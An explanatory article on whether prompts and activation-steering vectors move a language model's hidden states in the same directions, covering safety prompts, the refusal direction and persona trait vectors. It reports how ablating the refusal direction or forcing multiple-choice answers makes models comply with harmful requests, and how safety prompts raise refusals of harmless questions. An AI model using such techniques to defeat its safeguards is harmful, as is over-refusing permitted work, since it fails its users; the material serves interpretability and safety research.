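# Whether prompts and steering vectors move a language model's hidden states in the same directions

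## Hidden-state shifts and how to compare them

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The usual way to change its output is to add an instruction, a role to play or a few worked examples to the prompt. Activation steering instead adds a vector to the numbers the model computes internally to produce the next token, and leaves the prompt unchanged. Neither method alters the model's trained weights, and either can make the same model flatter its user, refuse a request or answer in Spanish.

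Prompting and steering can have the same effect on a model's output without sharing a mechanism. If an instruction to be flattering pushes the model's hidden state in the direction of a flattery vector, the vector would be part of the explanation of how the instruction works, and what researchers learn from steered models would carry over to prompted ones. Otherwise, steering is just another way to get the same output. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) stress in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that behaviour alone can't settle the question, because different computations can produce the same answer. Researchers therefore have to compare the hidden states, which takes some definitions and a little geometry.

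### How a prompt reaches a later token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector of numbers for each token, its hidden state or activation, and updates that vector through a stack of layers. In many models with seven or eight billion parameters the vector has 4,096 entries. The updates are additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the state after layer $\ell$ (leaving out a normalisation step) as

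$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state once the attention output is in. The hidden state is thus a running sum of everything that earlier components have written, and researchers call this sum the residual stream. Most steering methods add their vector to it.

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's state separately. Attention alone moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and for token $i$ a head adds up contributions from token $i$ itself and the tokens before it:

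$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j, \qquad a_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The four $W$ matrices are trained, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the vectors that the head compares. The weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1 over $j$ and determine how much token $i$ takes from token $j$.

If the later text stays fixed, a system prompt can change a later token's hidden state only when some attention head gives weight to the prompt's tokens, or to tokens in between that have already taken information from them. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, base their comparison of the two methods on this fact. With steering, the experimenter adds a vector directly to the hidden states at a chosen layer and chosen tokens, and its effect spreads through attention only afterwards. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ depends on the receiving token's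 own state, so the same prompt can move one word of the answer a lot and the next word very little. A steering vector added with fixed strength does not adjust to each token's state in this way.

### The prompt-induced shift and the steering vector

Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the prompt with the extra instruction, and $y$ for a response. The prompt-induced shift at layer $\ell$ and response token $i$ is

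$$p_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell,i}(x', y) - h_{\ell,i}(x, y).$$

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) use this definition in *Steer Like the LLM* for the total effect of a prompt accumulated over layers 1 to $\ell$. They also define a local version, which isolates a single layer's contribution. To compute it, they feed that layer the prompted states from the layer below, but replace the states of the steering prompt's own tokens with unsteered ones. The accumulated shift is the natural one to compare with a steering vector, because both are displacements of the residual stream.

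The most common form of steering, constant steering, replaces $h_{\ell,i}$ with $h_{\ell,i} + \alpha v$ at every steered token, using the same vector $v$ and strength $\alpha$. At the layer of the intervention, the steering-induced shift $s$ is $\alpha v$. In later layers, $s$ also includes the effects of the addition on subsequent computation.

The vector itself usually comes from a difference in means. The researcher collects a set $D^+$ of examples with the behaviour and a set $D^-$ without it, runs the model on both and subtracts the average activations:

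$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x).$$

The recipe takes little compute and no training, but the resulting vector includes every average difference between the two sets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which presents a method for building such sets automatically, argues that they often differ in length, syntax and answer format as well as in the intended concept. If the flattering examples are also longer, for instance, the flattery vector will partly represent length.

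Averaging produces a constant vector, which can match only the part of a prompt's effect that is common to all inputs. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how large that part is in three language models and three vision-language models. They gave each model the same texts or images under two different instructions and fitted increasingly flexible maps from one set of hidden states to the other. Pure translation, which adds the same vector to every hidden state as steering does, explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. Rotation, rescaling and the mixing of dimensions, which a single steering vector can't reproduce, added smaller shares, mostly in the middle and later layers.

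*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes checking an individual steering vector by comparing its direction with that of each example's activation difference. The vector is the mean of these differences, so if they point in widely different directions, it describes none of them well.

### Projection, cosine similarity and relative error

Three measures do most of the work in this literature. The projection of a shift $p$ on a unit direction $u$ is the number $u^\top p$, the distance that the shift travels along $u$. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

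$$c = \frac{s^\top p}{\|s\|\,\|p\|}.$$

Relative error, $\|s - p\| / \|p\|$, compares the steering shift $s$ with the prompt shift $p$ in both size and direction. It is 0 if steering reproduces the prompt's shift exactly and 1 if steering does nothing ($s = 0$). Above 1, the steered state is further from the prompted state than the original state was. Heyman and Vandeputte also measure the relative error between two differently worded prompts that ask for the same trait. This is a more reasonable standard for a steering vector than 0, which a paraphrased prompt would not reach either.

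The measures are tied together by a short derivation. Let $k = \|s\|/\|p\|$ be the ratio of the two lengths. Expanding the square gives $\|s-p\|^2 = \|s\|^2 + \|p\|^2 - 2\,s^\top p$, and dividing by $\|p\|^2$ gives

$$\left(\frac{\|s-p\|}{\|p\|}\right)^2 = 1 + k^2 - 2kc.$$

If a steering shift has cosine $c = 0.5$ with the prompt's shift and the same length, so $k = 1$, the squared error is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The steered state is then no closer to the prompted state than the unsteered state is. Steering reduces the error only when $k < 2c$. The best length is $k = c$, where the squared error falls to $1 - c^2$. For a cosine of 0.5, that still leaves a relative error of 0.87.

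| Cosine $c$ | Length ratio $k$ | Projection of $s$ on the prompt's direction (prompt's own = 1) | Relative error | Lowest error at any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.995 |

In the third row, the steering shift and the prompt shift have the same projection onto the prompt's direction, so a study that reported only projections would find a perfect match. But the cosine is middling and the relative error is much higher than with no steering, because the vector also moves the state a long way perpendicular to that direction.

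Cosines are even harder to interpret in high dimensions. The squared cosines between a random unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and a chance cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. For $d = 4096$ that is 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six times that and would easily pass a significance test against random directions, but a vector with that cosine can account for at most 1% of the squared length of the prompt's shift. Random directions are also a lenient baseline, because a real model's states are not spread evenly through their space. A vector for an unrelated trait is a stricter baseline.

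Shih and colleagues found that two interventions often produced the same intended behaviour while moving a model's hidden states in largely different directions, though neither intervention was a prompt. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, located a small set of directions where it stores part of that state, and overwrote the stored value. They then tried to produce the same change with a function vector, a steering vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads. The direct edit produced the intended next state in 80% of test cases and the function vector in 64%. The function vector's update was 2.19 times as long as the direct edit, and the median cosine between them was 0.254. The formula gives a relative error of about 2.2 for these values, and rescaling could not bring it below 0.97.

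### How a comparison goes wrong

Some steering vectors agree with prompt-induced shifts because they are computed from them. Heyman and Vandeputte list several well-known methods that take a difference in means from runs in which the model is prompted to show or suppress a behaviour. The resulting vector is close to an average prompt-induced shift. If further prompts of the same kind also shift hidden states along this vector, that shows the shifts resemble their own average, but it does not show that two independent methods converge.

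Steering vectors can be made more independent of prompting by extracting them from text that displays the behaviour without any instruction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) held the steering procedure fixed in three models and varied only the activations used to build the vector. Vectors from prompts without any answer, read at the last token, succeeded in 48% of cases on average, compared with 20% for vectors from answers without a prompt, averaged over all tokens. The vectors most independent of prompting are also the ones that steer worst, so it is hard to get both independence and a strong effect in the same study.

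Any added text shifts the hidden states, whatever it is about. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, study why models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They put eight turns of generic dialogue before the question and tested a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant. On questions where an assistant model follows the hint, the base model's rate of following it rose from 22% to 69%. The same eight texts, written without chat roles, did not make hints more effective, so an added prompt can change behaviour through its format. The form of the shift does not reveal the prompt's subject either. Some of the prompt pairs that Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared start from an irrelevant question about the capital of France, and translation dominates there just as it does between two relevant instructions. A large common shift therefore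 does not show that a prompt has engaged the concept its author had in mind. A comparison needs a neutral prompt of similar length and format, whose shift the researcher can subtract. Ye and colleagues do something similar when they build steering vectors. They subtract from each state a matched state for the shared ending of the prompt alone, and the resulting vectors steer better.

Studies also differ in where they measure the shift. Cheng and Kriegeskorte use the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered, and find that the shift there grows with depth. Heyman and Vandeputte use the tokens of the response. The shifts at these positions may differ, and Ye and colleagues have evidence that the positions carry different information. When the source text was a prompt alone, the last token gave better vectors than an average over all tokens (48% against 33%). When it also included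 an answer, the average did better (43% against 25%). Ye and colleagues think the useful signal is in states where the model is about to produce the behaviour, and fades once the behaviour is in the text. A steering vector taken from one position can therefore fail to match a prompt's shift at another, even if the two would match when measured at the same position.

The last difficulty is that a prompted model writes different words. A model told to flatter, for example, may open with praise for the question instead of the answer. If one subtracts the hidden states at the fifth word of each response, much of the difference will come from the fifth words being different. The definition of $p$ above avoids this by using the same response $y$ in both terms. Heyman and Vandeputte let the model write a response under the added prompt and then run it over that same response with the original prompt.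 A steered run must likewise be compared with an unsteered run over the same response. However, because both runs process the flattering response, which the model would not have written unprompted, any effect those words have by themselves on the hidden states cancels in the subtraction. The difference therefore measures only the prompt's effect beyond that of the words it led the model to write, and may understate the prompt's total influence on a long answer.

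### From correlated projections to shared circuits

Even careful comparisons can support claims of very different strength. The weakest evidence is a correlation between projections, where prompts that elicit more of a behaviour also move the hidden state further along the steering direction. The correlation covers only one direction out of thousands. A forceful prompt may also move the state further along many directions at once, in which case the correlation would also appear for vectors unrelated to the behaviour.

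Aligned directions are better evidence if the cosine clearly exceeds what a neutral prompt gives. But a direction can match the prompt's perfectly and still not cause the behaviour. Shih and colleagues gave models ten worked examples of a task, with either correct or shuffled answers, and took the difference between the two hidden states at the last prompt token as the natural shift. For English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, they scaled this shift to the length of a working function vector. Scaling kept its cosine with the prompt's shift at 1, but the scaled shift had no clear effect on the answers. It scored −0.10, on a scale where restoring the correct-prompt states at all later layers counts as 1, while the function vector scored 0.82. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scaled shift did work for changing verbs from present to past tense, scoring 0.61 against 0.54 for the function vector.

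The function vectors in these tests were 26 times as long as the median natural shift in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. A vector $k$ times as long as the natural shift has a relative error of at least $k - 1$, so the error for a typical prompt was at least about 25 in Llama and 76 in Qwen. When scaled down to the natural length, the same vectors had almost no effect. The full-length vectors are therefore very unlikely to have worked by recreating the state that the correct examples produce at that layer.

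A small relative error would therefore be much stronger evidence than a high cosine, since it leaves little room for such sideways movement. But the error has to be small across tokens and layers. When Shih and colleagues copied the correct-prompt state into the shuffled run at the last token of a single layer, the states matched exactly at that point, but the effect was 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama. Earlier tokens still carried information from the shuffled examples, and later layers kept using it. This result may be specific to tasks that a model has to infer from examples, and the experiment covers only one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the state at a single layer in the same way, but with plain instructions, and recovered much of the target prompt's behaviour, some of it with translation alone.

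These comparisons measure only resemblance. To test causally whether the prompt's effect depends on the steering direction, an experimenter can remove that direction from the prompted run. For a unit direction $u$, this means replacing each hidden state $h$ with $h - (u^\top h)\,u$ while keeping the prompt in place. If the behaviour disappears, and removing other directions does not have the same result, then the prompt's effect depends on $u$. This is stronger evidence than any cosine similarity because the test intervenes on the prompt's own mechanism, but it does not show that the prompt and the vector work alike throughout. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls refusal need not be the only or complete way a model represents refusal. Every route to a behaviour may also have to pass through a direction close to the output.

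The strongest claim is that prompts and steering vectors use the same circuit, meaning the same attention heads and MLPs with the same connections between them. Researchers test this with activation patching, in which they copy a component's activation from one run into another and check whether the behaviour carries over. Gupta and colleagues provide evidence of this kind, but for fine-tuning instead of steering. Resetting eight attention heads to their values without the hint undid between 54% and 73% of the wrong answers in base models fine-tuned on about 200 generic examples. Eight turns of dialogue in the prompt produced the same weakness without training, and resetting six of the circuit's heads then undid about half of the wrong answers. Resetting random heads had almost no effect in either case. But in the one model where they traced the path between heads, the later heads also passed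 on the effect of randomly chosen earlier ones. Two causes can act through the same later heads but reach them by different routes, so a study of shared circuits has to trace the connections (which tokens a head attends to, and what it writes) as well as count the shared heads.

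## Safety prompts and the refusal direction

Developers often place a safety prompt before a chat model's input. This is a short text that asks the model to be helpful and to avoid harmful or illegal content. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, considered two explanations for why this works. The recognition hypothesis is that models are poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the prompt sharpens the distinction. If so, the prompt should move the hidden states of the two kinds of request further apart. The refusal hypothesis is that models recognise harmful requests well enough but answer them anyway, and the prompt makes refusal more likely. In that case, the prompt should move the hidden states of both kinds towards refusal, and the model should start to refuse some harmless requests too.

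### Eight chat models with and without a safety prompt

Harmful and harmless requests usually also differ in wording and length. To limit these differences, Zheng and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo write pairs of "How to" questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative to deceive others and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They discarded pairs in which gpt-3.5-turbo refused the harmless question, checked the rest by hand, and kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, which average 14.0 and 13.8 tokens respectively.

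They put these questions to eight chat models, each with seven billion parameters. They tested each model with no safety prompt and with three different ones: the official prompt for Meta's Llama 2, a shortened version of it, and Mistral's official prompt. Each model answered each question 20 times. For harmless questions, an answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". For harmful questions, any answer that the safety classifier LlamaGuard judged safe counted as a refusal, even if it was merely evasive.

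| Model | Harmful questions with a compliant answer, no prompt (%) | Same, Llama 2 prompt (%) | Harmless questions with a refusal, no prompt (%) | Same, Llama 2 prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| codellama-instruct | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| vicuna-v1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| orca-2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| mistral-instruct-v0.2 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
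| openchat-3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| openchat-3.5-1210 | 58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

These percentages are shares of questions, and a harmful question counts if the model complied in at least one of 20 answers. The changes look smaller when measured in single answers. Orca-2 complied in 330 of 2,000 answers to harmful questions without a prompt and in 2 with the Llama 2 prompt, and llama-2-chat's refusals of harmless questions rose from 54 answers to 112. The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the shortened prompt, mistral-instruct-v0.1 still complied at least once on 55% of the harmful questions.

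For the internal comparison, Zheng and colleagues took the hidden state of the last input token at the top layer, just before the model begins its answer. They collected 800 states per model (200 questions, each under four prompt conditions) and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They then fitted one straight boundary between harmful and harmless questions, and another between refused and answered ones. Their refusal direction is perpendicular to the second boundary and points towards more refusal.

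Harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. Instead, all three prompts moved the questions in similar directions, partly along the refusal direction, most clearly for harmful questions. Because the prompts also increased refusals of harmless questions, Zheng and colleagues rejected the recognition hypothesis and accepted the refusal hypothesis.

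### How much the two-dimensional picture shows

The behavioural results support the refusal hypothesis well, but the geometric evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Zheng and colleagues write that the movements "usually have non-zero components" along the refusal direction, but this is true of almost any movement in a plane, because the component is zero only if the movement is exactly perpendicular to that direction. The cosine between two random directions in a plane averages 0.64 in absolute value, far more than in the full space of hidden states. Stronger evidence would show how consistently the movements point towards more refusal and how much of their length lies that way, but the plots come with no cosines or projections to settle this. The plotted plane also captures only 23% of the variance in codellama-instruct and 55% in llama-2-chat, so a large part of the prompts'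 effect may lie outside it.

A more serious problem is that Zheng and colleagues fitted the refusal direction on all 800 states, prompted and unprompted together, so the direction depends on the prompts whose effect it is supposed to explain. Suppose a safety prompt shifted every question by the same vector merely because it made the input longer, and caused refusal through some other change outside the plane. Prompted questions would still be refused more often, so the fitted direction would tilt towards the shift, and the shift would look like a movement towards refusal. The risk is greatest where prompts change behaviour most. Mistral-instruct-v0.1 complied in 1,047 of 2,000 answers to harmful questions without a prompt and in 47 with the Llama 2 prompt, so the presence of a prompt predicts refusal very well. The risk is small in llama-2-chat, which never complied with a harmful question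 in either condition. But refusal there coincides almost perfectly with harmfulness, so a movement along the fitted direction could reflect either one. Fitting the direction on unprompted questions alone would have removed the circularity. Testing a neutral system prompt would have shown whether the three safety prompts produce similar shifts because of their safety content or only because they are system prompts.

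The choice of layer also matters. The model chooses the next token directly from the top layer's state, so a direction that separates refused from answered questions there may mostly separate states that lead to "I cannot" from states that lead to anything else. If so, measuring a shift along that direction is close to measuring the change in behaviour itself.

The test of the recognition hypothesis used deliberately unambiguous questions, which the models separated even without safety prompts, so the prompts had little room to improve recognition. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real requests can be much harder to judge.

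### Training a prompt to move along the direction

Zheng and colleagues also tested the direction by intervention. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), starts from a written safety prompt and treats the vectors that represent its tokens as trainable numbers, a so-called soft prompt. The model's weights stay fixed. Let $h_0$ be a question's top-layer state under the written prompt and $h_\theta$ its state under the trained one. With $V$ holding the first four principal components and $w$ the refusal direction fitted among them, the quantity

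$$\Delta = w^\top V^\top (h_\theta - h_0)$$

measures how far training has moved the question towards refusal. The main training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $l$ is 1 for harmful questions and 0 for harmless ones. Minimising it pushes harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless questions against it. A second term does the same for the harmfulness direction, and a third penalises changes outside the four components, so that the model's other abilities survive.

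They trained on the 200 questions and tested on two other sets of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench. When training started from the Llama 2 prompt, average compliance fell from 9.8% to 1.6% on MaliciousInstruct and from 10.3% to 1.4% on AdvBench, while refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. A soft prompt trained in the usual way, on examples of good and bad answers, lowered compliance only to 5.0% on MaliciousInstruct and 6.8% on AdvBench.

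The most informative test left out the refusal term $\mathcal{L}_r$ but kept the harmfulness term. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 7.8% and 10.0%, close to its level with the written prompt. Training the states to differ more by harmfulness therefore did not make the models refuse harmful requests more often, as expected under the refusal hypothesis. However, it reduced llama-2-chat's refusals of harmless requests from 19% to 7%, so recognizing harmfulness seems to play some part in which requests a model refuses.

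DRO shows that a soft prompt optimised to move states along this direction changes refusal. It doesn't show that written safety prompts work the same way, since a soft prompt can take values that no text produces. However, Zheng and colleagues found that the trained vectors stayed close to the original ones. When they mapped each vector back to the nearest token, only 6 of 24 trained prompts differed from their starting text. The prompt must also change earlier layers to move the top one, and DRO doesn't identify which of those changes cause the refusal.

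### A refusal direction extracted without safety prompts

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) avoided the circularity by obtaining a refusal direction from requests alone. They computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for each combination of layer and template token after the user's request. They chose the vector whose removal most reduced refusal on held-out harmful instructions, provided that adding it made the model likely to refuse harmless instructions and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because removing a direction there might simply prevent the model from producing the opening words of a refusal. For Llama-2 7B, they selected a vector from layer 14 of 32.

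They then tested the refusal direction in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Adding it at the layer it came from, at every token, made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When the direction was removed at every layer and token, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests gave unsafe answers. Because these tests intervened on the model itself and used held-out requests, they give much stronger evidence that this direction causes refusal than there is for a direction fitted to a plot.

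It is less clear what the direction represents. The two sets of instructions differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them, and Arditi and colleagues note that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger". The steering method *ALTSTEER* (2026) avoids part of this ambiguity by contrasting harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful ones that it answers.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by token position. In three chat models, they compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the template that follows it, using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the answered harmful requests had states close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the template,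 their states were close to those of harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Unsteered models answered no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. The refusal direction therefore makes a model decline a request without changing its judgement of whether the request is harmful.

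This supports the distinction that Zheng and colleagues drew, but it also shows a limitation of their test. They measured only the last input token, where refusal dominates. A safety prompt could sharpen the representation of harm at the end of the request, and a plot of the last input token might show little of that change.

### Projections under different prompts

Arditi and colleagues, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), found that prompts that suppress refusal also lower the hidden state's alignment with the refusal direction. Prompts can do this without mentioning safety. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues asked each question about hazardous knowledge in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. They extracted the refusal direction from a separate set of refused and answered prompts. For questions that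 Llama-3.1-8B refused in most open-ended attempts, the cosine between the hidden state and the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11–0.12. In multiple-choice form it fell to 0.035–0.038, close to the 0.03 of benign requests, and the model almost never refused. The effect depended on the instruction to answer with a letter, which worked in either the system prompt or the user's message.

This comparison is cleaner than the one with safety prompts because the direction comes from other data and the questions are matched. The cosine is still a poor measure of how likely a model is to refuse. A reference set of plainly harmful requests had a cosine of 0.34, three times that of questions the model also refused more than half the time. The differences were much smaller and noisier in Qwen3-8B.

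Some causal evidence suggests that the letter instruction competes with refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten attention heads that promote the answer letters in Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a typical refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The refusal opening was still unlikely with the ten heads disabled, so they account for only a small part of the lost refusal.

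A high projection can also occur without a refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, extracted refusal directions from text and measured them in models that also accept images. Safe and unsafe images both had strong projections on the direction because image inputs share a component along it. When the researchers subtracted the average state for randomly coloured images, unsafe images moved towards the refused texts and safe images towards the accepted texts. A system prompt may likewise add a component along the refusal direction that is unrelated to safety.

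### Removing the direction while a safety prompt is present

If safety prompts work by moving states along the refusal direction, they should lose their effect when the model can no longer represent that direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this, though for a different purpose, by editing each model's weights so that no component could write along the direction. This is equivalent to removing the direction at every layer and token. They then gave the edited models 159 harmful requests, with and without a system prompt, and measured how often the models complied. The Llama 2 prompt in the table is the one Zheng and colleagues used.

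| Model, refusal direction removed | Compliance, no system prompt (%) | Llama 2 safety prompt (%) | "You are a helpful assistant." (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9 | 22.6 | – |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0 | 6.9 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9 | 4.4 | – |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8 | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 78.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2 | – | 78.0 |

In Llama-2 7B, the safety prompt lowered compliance by 57 percentage points even with the refusal direction removed. The prompt can therefore prevent harmful answers without acting through this direction. Safety prompts probably do more than add the refusal vector, at least in the Llama 2 models.

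This result is compatible with the prompt moving hidden states along the refusal direction in an intact model. The prompt may also have other effects that are enough to cause refusals once the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues also chose the direction using inputs without a system prompt, and refusal under a safety prompt might rely on a slightly different direction. A better test would measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, since the Llama 2 prompt increases these refusals in the intact model. If removing the direction eliminated that increase, it would show that this effect of the prompt depends on the direction.

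The Qwen results are harder to interpret. The Llama 2 prompt made almost no difference to the edited models, as expected if it acts only through the removed direction. But Arditi and colleagues do not report how the prompt affects unedited Qwen models on these requests, so it may have little influence on those models too. They lean towards the explanation that the model families respond differently to system prompts. Across twelve conditions (ten prompts, an empty prompt and no prompt), the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 30.0% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

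Later work offers possible reasons why refusal can survive the removal of one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests that treat the model as human. Removing a direction derived from safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for several other kinds. A direction computed from all eleven kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly, so they share a component. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) identifies initially inactive features in Gemma and Llama models that contribute to refusal. Any of these findings could explain how a safety prompt still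 works in an edited Llama 2 model, but none of the three experiments tested safety prompts.

Models can also learn to refuse without the refusal direction. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while removing that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. The trained models resisted attacks that remove the direction, and the success rate across six kinds of attack fell by about 95%. Xie and colleagues computed the direction once, before training, so the models may have learned to refuse along a new direction.

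## Persona system prompts and trait vectors

A system prompt can also give a chatbot a personality, for instance by telling it to be warm and encouraging. A trait vector, which is a difference-in-means vector for a characteristic such as empathy or sycophancy, can have a similar effect without the instruction. Trait vectors usually come from system prompts that tell the model to show or suppress the trait, whereas Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction came from requests alone. Some agreement between trait vectors and persona prompts therefore results from how the vectors are made, so the most informative tests use prompts unlike the ones that produced the vector.

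### How to make a trait vector

Several groups have reproduced the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), among them Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. It goes as follows:

1. From a short description of the trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions that should bring out the trait, and a scoring rubric. Half of the questions serve to build the vector and half to test it.
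2. The target model answers the first half of the questions under every prompt.
3. Another model, acting as judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers discard answers that are incoherent or don't follow their prompt.
4. They average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over all answers to the positive prompts and all answers to the negative ones.
5. At each layer, they subtract the negative average from the positive one.

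For empathy, a positive prompt might tell the model to listen and reflect the person's feelings with compassion, while a negative prompt might tell it to stick to facts and treat the feelings as irrelevant. Under each prompt, the model then says how it would support a friend who has just lost a job. Step 3 filters the answers because a model told to be cruel may stay polite, and its polite answers would weaken the contrast between the two sets. *Persona Matters* (2026) keeps only answers that score at least 50 for both the trait and coherence.

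A trait vector is not exactly an average prompt-induced shift, because the two sets of answers contain different words. Let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be the same question under the two opposed prompts, $y^+$ and $y^-$ the answers, and $\bar h$ the average state over an answer's tokens. Each question contributes

$$\bar h(x^+,y^+)-\bar h(x^-,y^-)=\bigl[\bar h(x^+,y^+)-\bar h(x^-,y^+)\bigr]+\bigl[\bar h(x^-,y^+)-\bar h(x^-,y^-)\bigr].$$

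The first bracket is the effect of changing only the prompt, and the second is the effect of changing only the answer. The recipe adds the two, so a trait vector for empathy partly represents the instruction to be empathetic and partly the empathetic text.

Vectors made this way steer well for many traits, but not all. On Feng and colleagues' 0–100 scale, adding the "outgoing" vector at strength 2 raised the model's score from 45 to 98, and the "careless" vector raised it from 3 to 96. The "self-interested" vector raised it only from 8 to 21, a small increase that they attribute to safety training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the method to 53 traits.

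Different vectors can steer a model towards the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors throughout the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose intermediate versions are public. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet they still steered the finished chat model towards the trait. A persona prompt could also produce a trait while moving the hidden state in a direction quite different from the trait vector.

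### System prompts written at five levels of a trait

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used trait vectors to build an interface that shows people what personality their chatbot's system prompt is likely to produce. They extracted vectors for eight traits from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They scored a system prompt by projecting the hidden state at its final token onto each trait vector.

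To check the scores, they had the language model Claude Haiku write three-sentence system prompts that express a trait at a level from 1 to 5. It wrote five prompts per level, or 25 per trait. They then fit a linear regression of the projection on the requested level. The $R^2$ is the share of variation in the projections that the fitted line accounts for.

| Trait | $R^2$ at layer 20 |
|---|---|
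| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

An unrelated direction would average an $R^2$ of about 0.04 with 25 prompts, so even the value for hallucination is well above chance. But all the $R^2$ values are probably somewhat too high, because Karny and colleagues chose layer 20 for having the highest average $R^2$ and reported the fit on the same prompts.

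The result still shows that something distinguishing empathetic from unempathetic answers is present in the hidden state before the model receives a question. The vectors came from the tokens of answers, but the projections came from the end of the system prompt, when the model had read only its instructions.

It is less clear what the trait vectors respond to. Claude Haiku wrote both the opposed prompts behind the vectors and the graded prompts in the test, so the two sets probably share vocabulary. A direction that responded only to words like "compassion" could also have produced a high $R^2$. Karny and colleagues also scored each set of prompts only on its own trait's vector. A general direction for warmth might work equally well for empathy, sociality and encouragement. Scoring the empathy prompts on all eight vectors would have shown whether it does.

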